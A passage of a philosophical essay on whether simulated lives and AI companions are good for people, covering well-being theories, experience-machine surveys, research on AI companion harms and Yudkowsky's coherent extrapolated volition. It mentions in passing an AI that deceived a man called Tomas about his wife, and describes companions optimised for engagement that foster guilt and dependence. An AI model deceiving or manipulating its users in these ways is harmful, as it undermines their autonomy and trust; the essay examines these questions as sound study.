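The theory also has to specify whose life the informed person is choosing. Heathwood quotes the philosopher James Griffin, who points out that giving him caviar now would do him no favour, even if he would love it after proper training. Peter Railton and others therefore ask what a fully informed version of you would want for you as you are. Ana's informed self might love village politics and still not want them for her. It is also unclear whether anyone could be so well informed.

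These facts must be non-evaluative, meaning that they don't include claims about what is good. A desire theorist therefore can't count "real love is worth more than a simulation" among the facts Ana is missing, though her critic may be sure that she would leave if she understood it. If she knows all the non-evaluative facts and still wants to stay, the theory gives the critic no further grounds to object.

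John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who, fully aware of what she could achieve, wants above all to count the blades of grass on the lawns of Harvard. If she really is informed, then on this theory counting grass is the best life for her, which is hard to accept. Parfit adds a more offensive example, a man who knows all the alternatives and most wants to cause as much pain as he can without being caught. Some philosophers accept that such lives could be best for the people who want them, and point out that we can still condemn the sadist on moral grounds. Others conclude that the theory is wrong.

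### Goods on a list

Preferred but harmful outcomes are easy to explain on an objective list theory. Parfit's sample list of goods includes moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge, and awareness of true beauty. The bad things include deception, manipulation, and the loss of liberty. People can prefer a life that is short of the good things, but it is still bad for them.

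Ana's life meets this standard in some ways. Learning a language takes ability and effort, even if nobody outside the town can speak it. The autumn light on the harbour may be truly beautiful. Nobody has deceived her, and she is free to leave. But nobody in the town loves her, and she has nobody to be kind to. If the list includes friendship or mutual love, as many lists do, her life lacks something important. How much this matters depends on how much weight each item gets, and Parfit's list doesn't assign weights. If she ate alone in her flat most evenings before she left, the harbour town might be an improvement even by this standard.

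Perfectionists, such as the philosopher Thomas Hurka, try to explain why things belong on the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that something is good for people because it perfects human nature. If acquiring knowledge is part of human nature, then knowledge is good for us, and one can argue similarly about living with other people. This gives Ana's critic a reason to think her solitude is bad for her, beyond the list itself. The critic then has to defend a theory of human nature, and to settle whether ten years of arguing about money with a simulation develops a person's social abilities or only imitates their use.

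Objective list theorists argue that we want things because we think they are good, not the other way around. For example, we want to write a great novel because we think it would be a good thing to do. If someone asked Ana why she stays, she would probably talk about the light and the conversation at supper, not her desires. Nozick took this side in 1989, when he wrote that our connection to actuality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important.

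Heathwood answers that nearly everyone wants things like knowledge and friendship, which would explain why they look like universal goods. When we imagine a strange person who has no interest in them, it is at least as plausible that they would do her no good. Neither side can settle this by pointing to Ana, because they disagree about people like her.

### What a simulated partner cannot give

In *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts*, Symons and Sanwoolu ask why a relationship with an AI should be worth less than one with a person if the interactions are functionally equivalent. They first set aside what they call detachable goods, which we usually get from relationships but could in principle get elsewhere. These include the feeling of companionship, better health, entertainment and sexual satisfaction. A drug, for example, might one day remove the need for company.

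They argue that special obligations remain. Suppose a girl forgets her lunch and her mother brings it to school, where other children are hungry too. Impartially, all the children deserve the food equally, but if the mother divided it among them, her daughter could fairly feel neglected. Favouring particular people is part of being a parent or a friend, so a relationship without such obligations isn't really close.

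Symons and Sanwoolu doubt that an AI can have these obligations, partly because its time and attention are not scarce. In the film *Her*, a man called Theodore falls in love with an AI called Samantha and discovers that she is talking with thousands of other people at once. Unlike a human lover, she doesn't give up other possible lives to share his. An AI could imitate some human limits by giving Ana a partner who knows only her, gets tired, forgets things and grows old. Symons and Sanwoolu argue that such limits are not enough, because a partner must also be able to weigh different kinds of value. For example, someone who has promised to feed a friend's cat twice a day may have to decide whether he can skip one feeding to see his favourite comedian. They say an AI always has to reduce such considerations to one number that it optimises.

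That reply is not convincing. Developers usually train a neural network by improving a single number, but it doesn't follow that the trained network weighs everything on a single scale when it acts. Natural selection also shaped our ancestors according to something close to a single measure, reproductive success, yet their descendants care about other things, such as their cats. The reply also conflicts with the assumption that Ana's partner is equivalent to a human one, since a partner who could not weigh a promise against a night out would behave differently. The point about sacrifice is stronger, because Ana's partner had no other life to give up for her, however well he behaves.

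Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, ask whether a person can be a friend to an AI. Friends care about each other's good for its own sake, so the AI would need a good of its own. They compare a camel with a car. Both can be in good or bad condition, but a car is in good condition when it serves our purposes, while a camel eats and breathes to keep itself alive. They argue that existing AI companions are like the car, even though they talk. As an illustration, they invent Lamentbot, a program for therapists to practise on, which is working perfectly when the character it plays is in the deepest despair.

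If they are right, Ana is helping nobody when she sits up all night with her partner because he has a fever. But their argument is about existing AI, so it would not apply to a partner with interests of its own, as Butterscotch in the pony world seems to have. Such a partner would raise different moral problems.

So far this shows only that Ana lacks a good. Many good lives lack some good, including those of many people who never have children. Her choice is worse than the alternative on these grounds only if the harbour town kept her from a love she would otherwise have found, or if the relationship is bad in itself.

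Helton (2026), in *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship*, argues that bonding with an AI as if with a friend can be bad in itself for a person who prefers it. On this view, friendship is one of the central human capacities, and obstructing such a capacity is bad for people, much as it is bad to have someone persistently block your way down the pavement. A person who bonds with an AI in this way is trying to exercise the capacity for friendship and is bound to fail. Helton applies the argument even to people who know the relationship isn't mutual, because they may still experience it as mutual. Relief from severe loneliness could nevertheless outweigh the harm.

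In a comment under Helton's essay, Luke Roelofs objects that if you deliberately tie your own legs together, your inability to walk doesn't seem to be a problem. Ana set out to enjoy the company of something that doesn't care about her, and she succeeded. Helton's argument applies to her only if some part of her mind is also trying to have a mutual relationship. Roelofs suspects the real harm is that a person's social skills may decline. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius similarly worries that a sycophantic chatbot you can turn off whenever you want doesn't prepare you for friendship with people. Ana's partner isn't sycophantic, and Ana got on well with her cousin in the second year, but she might find the visit harder after ten years.

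Other philosophers defend these relationships. In *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good*, Munn and Weijers (2025) propose a more flexible idea of friendship that does not exclude AI for being unequal to us or for lacking some supposedly necessary capacity. They also reject the objection that AI friends displace more valuable human ones, and point to benefits such as the experience of emotional support. Symons and Sanwoolu could fully accept that benefit, because they count it among the detachable goods. Under a more flexible definition, Ana could call her partner a friend, but she would still have nobody in the town who would miss her if she left.

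### Goods that leave a person cold

Suppose an AI that aims at Ana's interests adopts an objective list and finds her a real husband. He is kind, honest and devoted to her, but she feels nothing for him. She goes through the motions of the marriage and thinks about the harbour. If the list requires mutual love, she won't have it unless she loves him back. But a list could also include a devoted family, or good works on the parish council, and she could have those without caring about them at all. It is hard to believe that they would make her life better for her.

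This is the objection that objective lists alienate people from their own good. Heathwood quotes a principle from Railton that expresses it: whatever is valuable for a person must be connected to what that person would find "in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if they were rational and aware. The parish council fails this test if no amount of information would interest Ana in it.

One reply is that a theory can be élitist and still be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so someone can think Ana's life is poor and also think that nobody should interfere with it. The list could even include autonomy, in which case running her own life would itself be good for her. So an objective list theorist need not want to impose the list on anyone, but these replies don't make it any easier to believe that the parish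 council is good for Ana.

A list theorist could also accept Railton's principle and say that Ana would be drawn to these goods if she were rational and aware. That may be true of some people. But if "rational" just means caring about the things on the list, the principle no longer rules anything out, and Ana is as alienated from these goods as before.

Parfit ends his appendix by suggesting a different answer, now known as a hybrid theory. Perhaps what is good for people is to have knowledge, mutual love or the awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them, and either the having or the wanting alone is worth little or nothing. Hedonists argue that knowledge or love would not be good for someone who neither enjoyed it nor wanted it to continue, so all the value must lie in the enjoyment. Parfit points out that this inference assumes the value of a whole is just the sum of the values of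 its parts.

On this view the unwanted husband does Ana no good, and the simulated partner does her little, because she wants him but there is no mutual love. Her language and the light on the harbour may count in full. This verdict is more believable than the one a bare list gives, but Heathwood doubts that hybrid theories fully accommodate the thought behind the objection. Ana could still complain that the theory puts almost no value on a relationship she has enjoyed for ten years, and that it does so by a standard she doesn't share. A milder hybrid could give her enjoyment some value of its own and reserve the greatest value for enjoying the right things.

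To improve Ana's life, an AI guided by a hybrid theory would have to provide what is missing and also change her preferences so that she wants it.

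## What do people choose when offered such things, and how do they fare?

Nozick expected people to refuse his experience machine, but he didn't survey anyone. Frank Hindriks, a philosopher who later did, told Mousa (2024), in *Experience machines*, that Nozick was sharing his own intuition. Since 2010, researchers have described the machine, and many variations on it, to students, philosophers and online volunteers. Their answers may not match what they would do if offered a real one. AI companions, which people do choose to use, are the nearest real case, although a chatbot on a phone is very different from Ana's harbour town.

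### Would people plug in?

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested Nozick's original story on first-year students in two philosophy and two marketing classes. Each student read one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's, 66 (about 84%) preferred reality.

In other surveys, too, most people said they would refuse. In a 2018 study by Hindriks and Igor Douven, 71% did, according to Lorenzo Buscicchi's article on the experience machine in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Professional philosophers answered much like the students. In the 2020 results on PhilPeople's *Survey Results* page, 77% of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter the machine or leaned against it, and 13% said they would or leaned towards it.

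Nozick was right about what most people would say, but they may not have had his reasons. Weijers also asked the students to explain their choice. According to Buscicchi, 34% of those who refused seemed to disregard something the story had stipulated. Some worried that the machine might break down, although the story assumes that it works. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had specified that everyone else could plug in too. A further 9% thought it would be depressing to come out every two years, which is a reasonable worry about Nozick's 1974 version. His 1989 version avoids it by connecting people for life.

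Disbelief in the scenario weakens the original result but doesn't reverse it. About 22 of the 66 refusals came from students who seemed to disregard the stipulations. Without them, 44 of the remaining 57 students still refused, or 77%. This calculation assumes that all 13 students who accepted the machine had understood the story. It also takes the written reasons at face value, and people sometimes invent a reason after choosing.

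Weijers attributed another 10% of the refusals to an overactive imagination, because these students called the machine scary or unnatural. Buscicchi objects that dismissing the "unnatural" complaint is unfair, since the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it.

Training in philosophy doesn't seem to make people much better at sticking to the story. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality gave a reason that ignored or embellished the story, compared with 39% of the laypeople. One philosopher explained that his girlfriend would be sad, which is a good reason to stay out of the machine but not evidence that life inside would be bad for him.

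### Waking up in the machine

People who refuse the machine are choosing both reality and the life they already have. To separate these motives, de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked people to imagine that they were already connected. As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes the story, a man comes to your door and explains that there has been a mistake and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

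The participants were undergraduates who had never studied philosophy, with 24 in each version. In the version with no details about their real life, 54% chose to return to it. In the version where they were really prisoners in a maximum security prison, only 13% did. In the third, they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, and 50% chose to return to that life.

De Brigard explains these answers by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, gives everyday evidence for it. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. Only about 10% accepted an offer to swap, although roughly half would have done so if each had wanted the item they liked better. In another, two groups of electricity customers compared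 six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of each group preferred the combination labelled as their current one, and only 6% wanted the other group's.

Psychologists find that people weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. Suppose the machine would give you new pleasures worth 15 but take away familiar things worth 10. You would be 5 better off, but if the loss counts double, the offer feels like gaining 15 and losing 20, so you refuse. If you were already in the machine, leaving would mean losing the 15, which feels like losing 30, and gaining only 10, so you would stay. In both cases you keep the life you already have, even though the value of each life hasn't changed.

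De Brigard concludes that it would be wrong to treat people's reaction to Nozick's experience machine story as evidence that they value contact with reality. He still holds this view. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as another explanation, since entering the machine means giving up a life they know for one they don't.

His results support a weaker conclusion better than this one. If people were attached only to the life they knew, most of those who woke up in the machine should have stayed there. But 13 of the 24 who knew nothing about their real life were willing to leave everyone and everything they knew for it. Some may just have been curious, but many presumably cared that it was real. The bias could explain why the share choosing reality fell from 84% in Weijers's test of the original to 54% here, and a concern for reality could explain why it didn't fall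 further. The comparison is loose because the two groups of students came from different universities. With only 24 people in the group, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 72%.

Someone who cares a great deal about reality can still prefer a pleasant illusion to a prison cell. The prison result, the most dramatic of the three, is therefore not the reverse of Nozick's result, although people sometimes cite it that way.

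The philosopher Basil Smith found another problem in 2011. Leaving the machine would mean losing every relationship you have, but Nozick never made it clear whether entering it would. Weijers reports that Smith put a similar question to a more varied group of people in two countries and stressed that they would have to start again in reality. About 71% chose to stay connected, compared with 59% in a version of De Brigard's question that emphasised how different life outside would be. Some of what looks like a bias may therefore be affection. Someone who has just learned that his wife of thirty years is a simulation may be unable to leave her, and that isn't obviously irrational. Ana knew from the start what her partner was, but after ten years she might feel the same way.

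### Choosing for a stranger

Weijers tried to write a story that favoured neither life in a machine nor life in reality. His students read about a stranger called Boris, who has learned that he has spent half his life in each without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose machine or reality for good, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked the students to ignore the effects on Boris's family and on society, and to say what Boris should do *for himself*.

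About 55% of the 77 students who read this version chose the machine, compared with 16% for Nozick's original. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018), the slides for a later talk, breaks this difference of roughly 40 percentage points into three steps. Rewriting the story to remove distractions raised the share choosing the machine by 16 points. Asking about a stranger instead of the reader added 12 points, and making the stranger equally accustomed to both lives added another 12. By this measure, status quo bias in the narrow sense accounts for less than a third of the change, though choosing for somebody else probably also reduces that bias.

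Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argues that this doesn't rescue hedonism. Boris's life is far more enjoyable in the machine, so someone who values reality for its own sake could still advise him to give it up for the extra pleasure. Rowland finds support in De Brigard's results. Only 13% of the students wanted a real life in prison, but 50% wanted one in Monaco, as we would expect if people care about both pleasure and reality and trade one against the other.

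Rowland rewrote the story to make the two lives equally happy and gave it to 81 people he recruited online. This time, 73 of them said Boris should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The survey had no option for people who thought it made no difference. Buscicchi thinks this mistake severely undermines the study. He also points out that if two lives are equally pleasant and only one is real, choosing the real one means giving up no pleasure, so even a convinced hedonist should choose it in case hedonism is wrong.

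Rowland anticipated the first objection. Only one of the 73 people who chose reality wrote that it made no difference, and most explained that reality matters in itself. That is a fair answer, but it doesn't address the second objection, because people who would choose reality when they lose nothing by it may not give up much for it. Rowland's survey suggests that nearly everyone would choose reality if the two lives were otherwise equal, and Weijers's suggests that slightly more than half would let Boris sacrifice it for a much happier life.

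### Who else is out there?

By 2018, Weijers wanted to know how much of people's attachment to reality was an attachment to other people. He asked 140 American adults online to imagine that it was 2062 and somebody had offered them a permanent place in an experience machine. Inside, they would meet no real people, only improved versions of their favourite ones, but they would believe it was all real. They would be free of the illnesses and disabilities of normal life. Forty-two percent thought accepting was the best thing they could do for themselves.

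A second group of 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own and could never be contacted again, inside a machine or out. In this version, 68% thought it best to accept. They apparently found ordinary life much less attractive without the people they loved, and preferred imitations of those people to being without them entirely.

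| The choice | Who answered | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's original machine | 79 students | 16% |
| Stay connected, knowing nothing about your real life | 24 students | 46% |
| Stay connected, when your real life is in prison | 24 students | 87% |
| Stay connected, when you are really a millionaire in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| What is best for Boris, who was much happier in the machine | 77 students | 55% |
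| What is best for Boris, if both lives are equally happy | 81 adults online | 10% |
| What is best for you, in a private machine | 140 adults online | 42% |
| The same, if your family and friends have already plugged in | 101 adults online | 68% |

The rise from 16% in 2012 to 42% in 2018 doesn't prove that people have come to view the machine more favorably, because both the wording and the kind of respondent changed. Weijers told Mousa that as people become more familiar with virtual technology, they will care less and less whether something is virtual. Testing this would require asking similar people the same question many years apart.

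He also looked for traits that predicted who would plug in. In the first group, people who were more interested in virtual reality or had felt more depressed in the past week were more likely to accept, and those who said their lives were flourishing were more likely to refuse. He warns that he tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these patterns may be due to chance. None of the three appeared clearly in the second group. If the link with depression is real, it would matter a great deal for a design that defers to actual preferences, because someone might agree to enter the machine permanently during a bad week.

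The number of options also matters. Hindriks and Douven offered people two alternatives to the machine: a pill that gives similarly good experiences but leaves the person in the ordinary world, and a pill that improves a person's abilities without changing how the world appears. According to Mousa, 53% would take the first pill and 89% the second, while only about 30% would enter the machine. Buscicchi thinks the first pill is too different from the machine to compare directly, because the pill changes how people feel about the world and not what they perceive. But the results suggest that many people who want to feel better would rather not leave reality to do so. If an AI offered Peter only his old life or the fantasy world, it wouldn't find out whether he would have preferred some help with composing.

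Most of these surveys come from English-speaking countries. In a study at a Chinese university, K. Inglis (2021) described a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that supplies constant pleasure, rather like heroin, but no virtual world. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Buscicchi notes that a question about everyone's future may prompt people to judge what is morally right rather than what is good for the person in the machine. This machine also offers much less than Peter or Ana got, since nobody connected to it could compose music or argue about money.

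The surveys fit Tomas, whose AI deceived him about his wife, better than they fit Ana, because the people in the machines don't know where they are. Someone who would hate to be fooled might be happy to live in a fantasy that she knows is one. Smith doubted more generally that anyone filling in a questionnaire can adopt the state of mind of a person who really faces such a decision. Buscicchi replies that calm, detached people may be better judges of what is valuable. That may well be true, but their detachment makes them worse guides to what people would do with a working machine in front of them.

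### People who have AI companions

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI companion as any AI system that provides a person with companionship, whatever its designers intended. Three of the best-known services, Character.ai, XiaoIce and Replika, each have millions of active users. The research group Common Sense Media estimated in 2025 that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month.

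Most of those teenagers are not in Ana's position. Someone who chats with a fictional character every other weekend hasn't replaced human company with a simulation, and the figure doesn't measure how many users are in love. Weijers told Mousa that more and more people call a chatbot their best friend or romantic partner, but this is an observer's impression rather than a count.

Users often express mixed feelings about these relationships. One person wrote anonymously on Reddit that their AI partner "has been treating me like no other person has ever treated me", but had also cried over the relationship and wondered whether it was wrong or bad for their mental health. People who post in a forum about AI partners are probably more attached or more troubled than the average user, so we can't infer from their posts how common either feeling is.

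In a 2025 controlled trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less social with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made some of them lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. Since every group had a chatbot, the trial also couldn't show how participants would have fared without one.

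### How a companion might do harm

Knox and colleagues describe how AI companions could harm people, and say that most of what they propose is speculation for others to test. They identify traits that might be harmful and suggest possible causes and effects of each. They discuss four traits in detail: the relationship has no natural end, the company may withdraw the product, the companion may act anxiously attached, and it may make users feel protective of it.

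The first trait they describe is that an AI companion can go on indefinitely, whereas a human relationship can end because people move away, fall out or die. One Replika user said he cared about his companion and realised that her existence depended on him, but couldn't see how to make sure she would be all right if he were ever unable to talk to her. Other users have reported guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting an account or leaving it idle, and some companions have described themselves as hurt or frightened by the idea. The hypothesis is that guilt may keep people in relationships they would otherwise have let end. An AI like Peter's, which learns from what people do, could easily mistake that guilt for affection.

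Designing a companion to die on schedule would not necessarily be kinder to its user. Children in the 1990s were distressed when their Tamagotchis, small digital pets, died of neglect. Knox and colleagues point to a gentler design, in which some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left. A companion product might end the relationship in a similar way, though nobody has shown that this would work for an adult who has spent years with a simulated lover.

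Knox and colleagues suggest that harmful traits may arise when developers optimise a system for engagement, as XiaoIce's did, or when a design serves what a person wants at the moment and ignores what the person wants to want. They compare the second to giving a cigarette to somebody who craves one but is trying to quit.

The worst reported cases are suicides in which an intense relationship with an AI companion allegedly played a part. These cases are serious enough to investigate, but individual cases can't show how often companions cause such deaths or prevent them. A person may also seek out a companion because they are already in despair.

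Companions might also do a lot of good. Knox and colleagues say companions could improve people's emotional well-being, autonomy and relationships with others. Even simple voice assistants can help autistic adolescents and people with multiple sclerosis or limited mobility. But the benefits of a voice assistant that helps someone turn on the lights are weak evidence about the effects of a simulated lover, and the broader benefits need testing as much as the harms do. For example, a shy man might practise difficult conversations with his companion and then find it easier to talk to his neighbours, or he might stop talking to them altogether.

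Whether a companion has harmed someone depends on the comparison. Knox and colleagues compare how people fare with how they would have fared without the companion, and with a more responsibly designed one. Suppose a jealous companion discourages a widow from seeing her friends. She might still be less lonely than she would have been without it, which counts in its favour under the first comparison. But if a better companion would have comforted her just as well and encouraged her to go out, the jealousy harmed her under the second. A trial that compared users only with non-users would not detect this harm.

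### When the user is content

Besides reduced emotional well-being, Knox and colleagues list harms such as reduced autonomy, deception, poorer human relationships and less connection with the physical world, for which they cite Nozick. A person could be very happy with a companion and still do badly on several of these. Researchers can measure some of them fairly well, for example by counting how often someone sees friends. But listing them as harms assumes that they are bad for people.

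Suppose a thousand people asked for a world like Ana's and there were only five hundred places. Researchers could assign the places by lottery and follow everyone for ten years, recording how many people left, how lonely each group felt, how many friends they kept, and what they regretted. If most of those who got a place left within three years and regretted going, the makers would have a strong reason to warn the next applicants, and perhaps to change the design.

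The residents of the harbour town might instead turn out to be happier than the people who missed out, and nearly all of them might be glad they went, though they had fewer friends and nobody who loved them. A hedonist would call this a success. Someone who thinks that mutual love is good for people whether or not they miss it could accept all the data and still say that the residents had lost something important. More years of data would show more about how the residents felt, but would not settle whether being loved matters for someone who is content without it.

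## Would people still choose these outcomes if they knew more and thought longer?

Ana's critic could stop comparing her with other people and ask what she would want if she knew more and had far longer to think. If she would then turn down the harbour town, choosing it was a mistake by her own standards, and the critic can say so without imposing an outside idea of the good life. An AI could aim to satisfy this idealised preference instead of her actual one. Philosophers had already used idealised preferences to define what is good for a person, and many of the objections to those definitions also apply to the AI.

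### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) makes the best-known proposal of this kind. It starts with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but you know it is in box B. It would be odd to give him box A and consider him well served because he got what he asked for. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A but his "volition" is box B.

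Yudkowsky describes the problem with handing over box A in several ways. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it, he would wish he had chosen the other one, he never wanted box A for itself but only the box with the diamond, and he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. In Fred's case all four descriptions favour box B, but in Ana's they don't all support the same conclusion. She has lived in the harbour town for ten years without disappointment or regret, and she knew what her partner was when she asked for him. Only the last description is much use to her critic, who would need to find a fact that would have changed her mind.

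Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up farther together. It would act only where those wishes agree, which raises problems that don't arise for one person.

"Knew more" covers Fred's mistake about the boxes. To illustrate "thought faster", Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see after another week's thought that three ropes and a teddy bear are enough. The phrase covers thinking more cleverly as well as thinking for longer.

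A harsher example illustrates "were more the people we wished we were." Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts other people and must be stopped. An AI that could look inside Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and has made up this justification. It would also find that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. He will eventually learn that such beings are a myth, but his wish to be free of hatred will only grow stronger. With less hatred, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to kill Steve, so Yudkowsky wouldn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

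Yudkowsky's phrase "had grown up farther together" means that the AI should consider how people would change one another, instead of working out what each would become alone. This could matter a great deal for Ana, who has spent ten years talking mostly to a simulation. If the AI imagined her spending those years among friends, she might well want friends, but the imagined Ana would already have had the kind of life her critic recommends.

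### How far to trust a distant self

The more an AI changes its model of Ana, the less clear it is that the resulting answer is hers. Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of how much to trust such an answer, and expected to replace them with something better.

| Measure | What it measures | Yudkowsky's explanation | A version for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the idealised wish is | There is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow | Half of the possible idealised Anas stay in the town and half leave |
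| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | You wouldn't want a banana if you got one, and would complain if you didn't | In the town she longs for her cousin's kitchen, and in the kitchen she longs for the town |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to you now | At a short distance you would readily agree, and at a long distance you would find the wish incomprehensible | An idealised Ana wants something for which Ana has no words |

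Fred's wish for box B is a short-distance volition, because he would agree with it as soon as he looked inside. His wish not to kill Steve is a medium-distance volition, because he would accept it only after much education and argument.

Yudkowsky suggested that distant selves should find it easier to veto our actions than to command them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this would justify encouraging people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Spread and distance should therefore weaken positive instructions much faster than prohibitions. Steering people into one narrow future should also take more agreement than ruling one out.

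The rule would give little weight to a distant self who told Ana to take up politics, and more to one who told her to stay out of the harbour town. This seems sensible if the town is one option among thousands. But if the town is the only thing Ana really wants, a veto on it feels to her much like an order to live somewhere else. The rule works best when the person has other options she likes nearly as much.

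Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky demoted the rule because he worried that it would make the programmers' first design too hard to change, even for people with good reason to change it. He now thought that such rules might suit a pleasant society but did not necessarily belong in the AI's starting instructions. He left the earlier version in to show that he was still developing his ideas, and added that he might scrap the whole proposal in 2005.

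Yudkowsky also considered having the programmers appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant, broad-minded person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome before they irrevocably started the AI. He was not sure the plan would need a judge, and he thought it would be hard to appoint one safely. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 would find much of it appalling, and he thinks a good future is guaranteed to contain things that would horrify us.

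Yudkowsky would let the judge stop the AI but not adjust the outcome. If the judge stops it, the programmers may try another reasonable way of working out what people want, but he would allow them only about three attempts. Choosing among three outcomes gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Someone who made sixteen attempts to find a good outcome would mostly be choosing the future personally.

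Suppose the AI predicts that most people would move into harbour towns if they knew more and thought longer, and the Last Judge is horrified. Her horror might mean that the programmers made a mistake, or it might be like the horror an American from 1800 would feel at an interracial marriage. She can give only one answer, and she has no way to distinguish the two cases except by her own values.

### Three idealised Anas

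Suppose that Ana's AI tests her wish before building the town.

The AI starts by giving its model of Ana more facts and changing nothing else. She already knows the truth about the town, so any fact that changes her mind is more likely to be about the alternative. Perhaps she asked for the town because she believed that at thirty-six she had no chance of meeting anyone, but the AI can predict that she would meet a bookbinder called Marek within a year and marry him. Ana would then be in Fred's position, and might well ask for something else. But if she asked for the town because she loved the idea of it, she may still choose it after learning about Marek.

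Reading about a marriage would teach Ana much less than living in one, so the AI has its model of her live through ten years with Marek and ten years in the harbour town, then asks which she would choose. She might find that having someone miss her when she is away matters more than she could have imagined. Or she might find that Marek is a good husband but that she keeps thinking about the harbour. The order might also affect her choice, since the town may seem empty after a happy marriage and the marriage may seem noisy after the town.

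Finally, the AI adds Ana's wish to be a better person. Whether the improved Ana would still choose the town depends on which of her faults bother her. If she has always wished she were more generous, the improved Ana may be unable to bear a town with nobody to be generous to. But the improved Ana may move there with fewer doubts than the real Ana if she has always wished she cared less about other people's opinions.

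This test can also mislead the critic. A more generous Ana might leave the town to help her sick cousin, but that wouldn't mean the town was bad for her. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that theories of this type usually exclude some desires when defining a person's own good, partly to allow for self-sacrifice. An AI designed to work out what is good for Ana would have to exclude such desires too.

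Sometimes a person needs only a little more time to reject such an outcome. Yudkowsky's friend wished for a million years with artificial lovers, but gave up the wish two years later. *Interpersonal Entanglement* doesn't mention him learning anything new about artificial lovers in that time. He said that he had become a bit more mature and that it was a long story. Yudkowsky blames the original wish partly on scope insensitivity, our tendency to respond to a huge quantity much as we would to a smaller one. Perhaps the friend imagined a million years as a much shorter time.

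If the friend had removed his own boredom, as he proposed, his later judgement might have been the same as his first, so a judgement shouldn't be trusted just because it came later. An AI that trusts the version of him that matured over the version that modified himself needs a rule about which changes are improvements. Ana is a harder case than either, because nobody has altered her mind and she has had ten years to get tired of the town.

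### Can anyone compare two lives?

Full-information accounts are theories of welfare based on fully informed desires. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that they are unworkable. The pseudonymous writer crazy88 and a co-author later asked whether Sobel's objections also undermine coherent extrapolated volition, since an AI might have to idealise individuals before it could idealise humanity.

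One difficulty is that we may need to live some lives to judge them, and living one can prevent us from experiencing another properly. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Nobody could sample all their possible first kisses, because after one kiss the next would no longer be a first. Similarly, once Ana has been married to Marek for ten years, she can't experience the harbour town as she would have when she first asked for it.

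Sobel considers avoiding this problem by having the person forget each life before starting the next, then regain all the memories at the end. Ana would then start both lives fresh. But he doubts that suddenly remembering a life is much like having lived it. When Ana remembers the town, she also remembers Marek, so she may be unable to recover how the town felt to someone who had never met him. With more than two lives, the process might drive her insane. The AI could require a sane adviser, but perhaps anyone similar enough to Ana to speak for her would also go insane.

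Sobel also points out that a person's outlook changes over time, so there will be many idealised Anas who may give different advice. It would be arbitrary to pick one, such as the Ana of day 387. An idealised Ana might also be so far above the real one that she sees an ordinary human life much as we would see life after severe brain damage. She might then tell the real Ana that she would be better off dead. This adviser may be making the familiar mistake of judging Ana's life by how far it falls short of her own, and not by what it is like for Ana. But an AI would have to correct for that mistake without removing whatever makes the adviser's opinion worth having.

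According to Norlin's (1995) review, Connie Rosati's 1995 paper *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* argues that a person may have no reason to care what her adviser, a better-informed version of herself, wants. If she points out her friends' faults, for example, her adviser must be able to sympathise with those friends to understand how much pain this causes them, but she may have no such sympathy herself. Telling her what a more sympathetic version of her would want is like telling someone who hates chocolate to order chocolate pie because a chocolate-loving version of her would enjoy it.

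Rosati also doubts that the adviser is possible. You can try liquorice ice cream and then peach without becoming a different person. But you need to be sensitive to others to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to them, and insensitive to appreciate a life of stubborn obliviousness. Someone who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left on which to base a preference.

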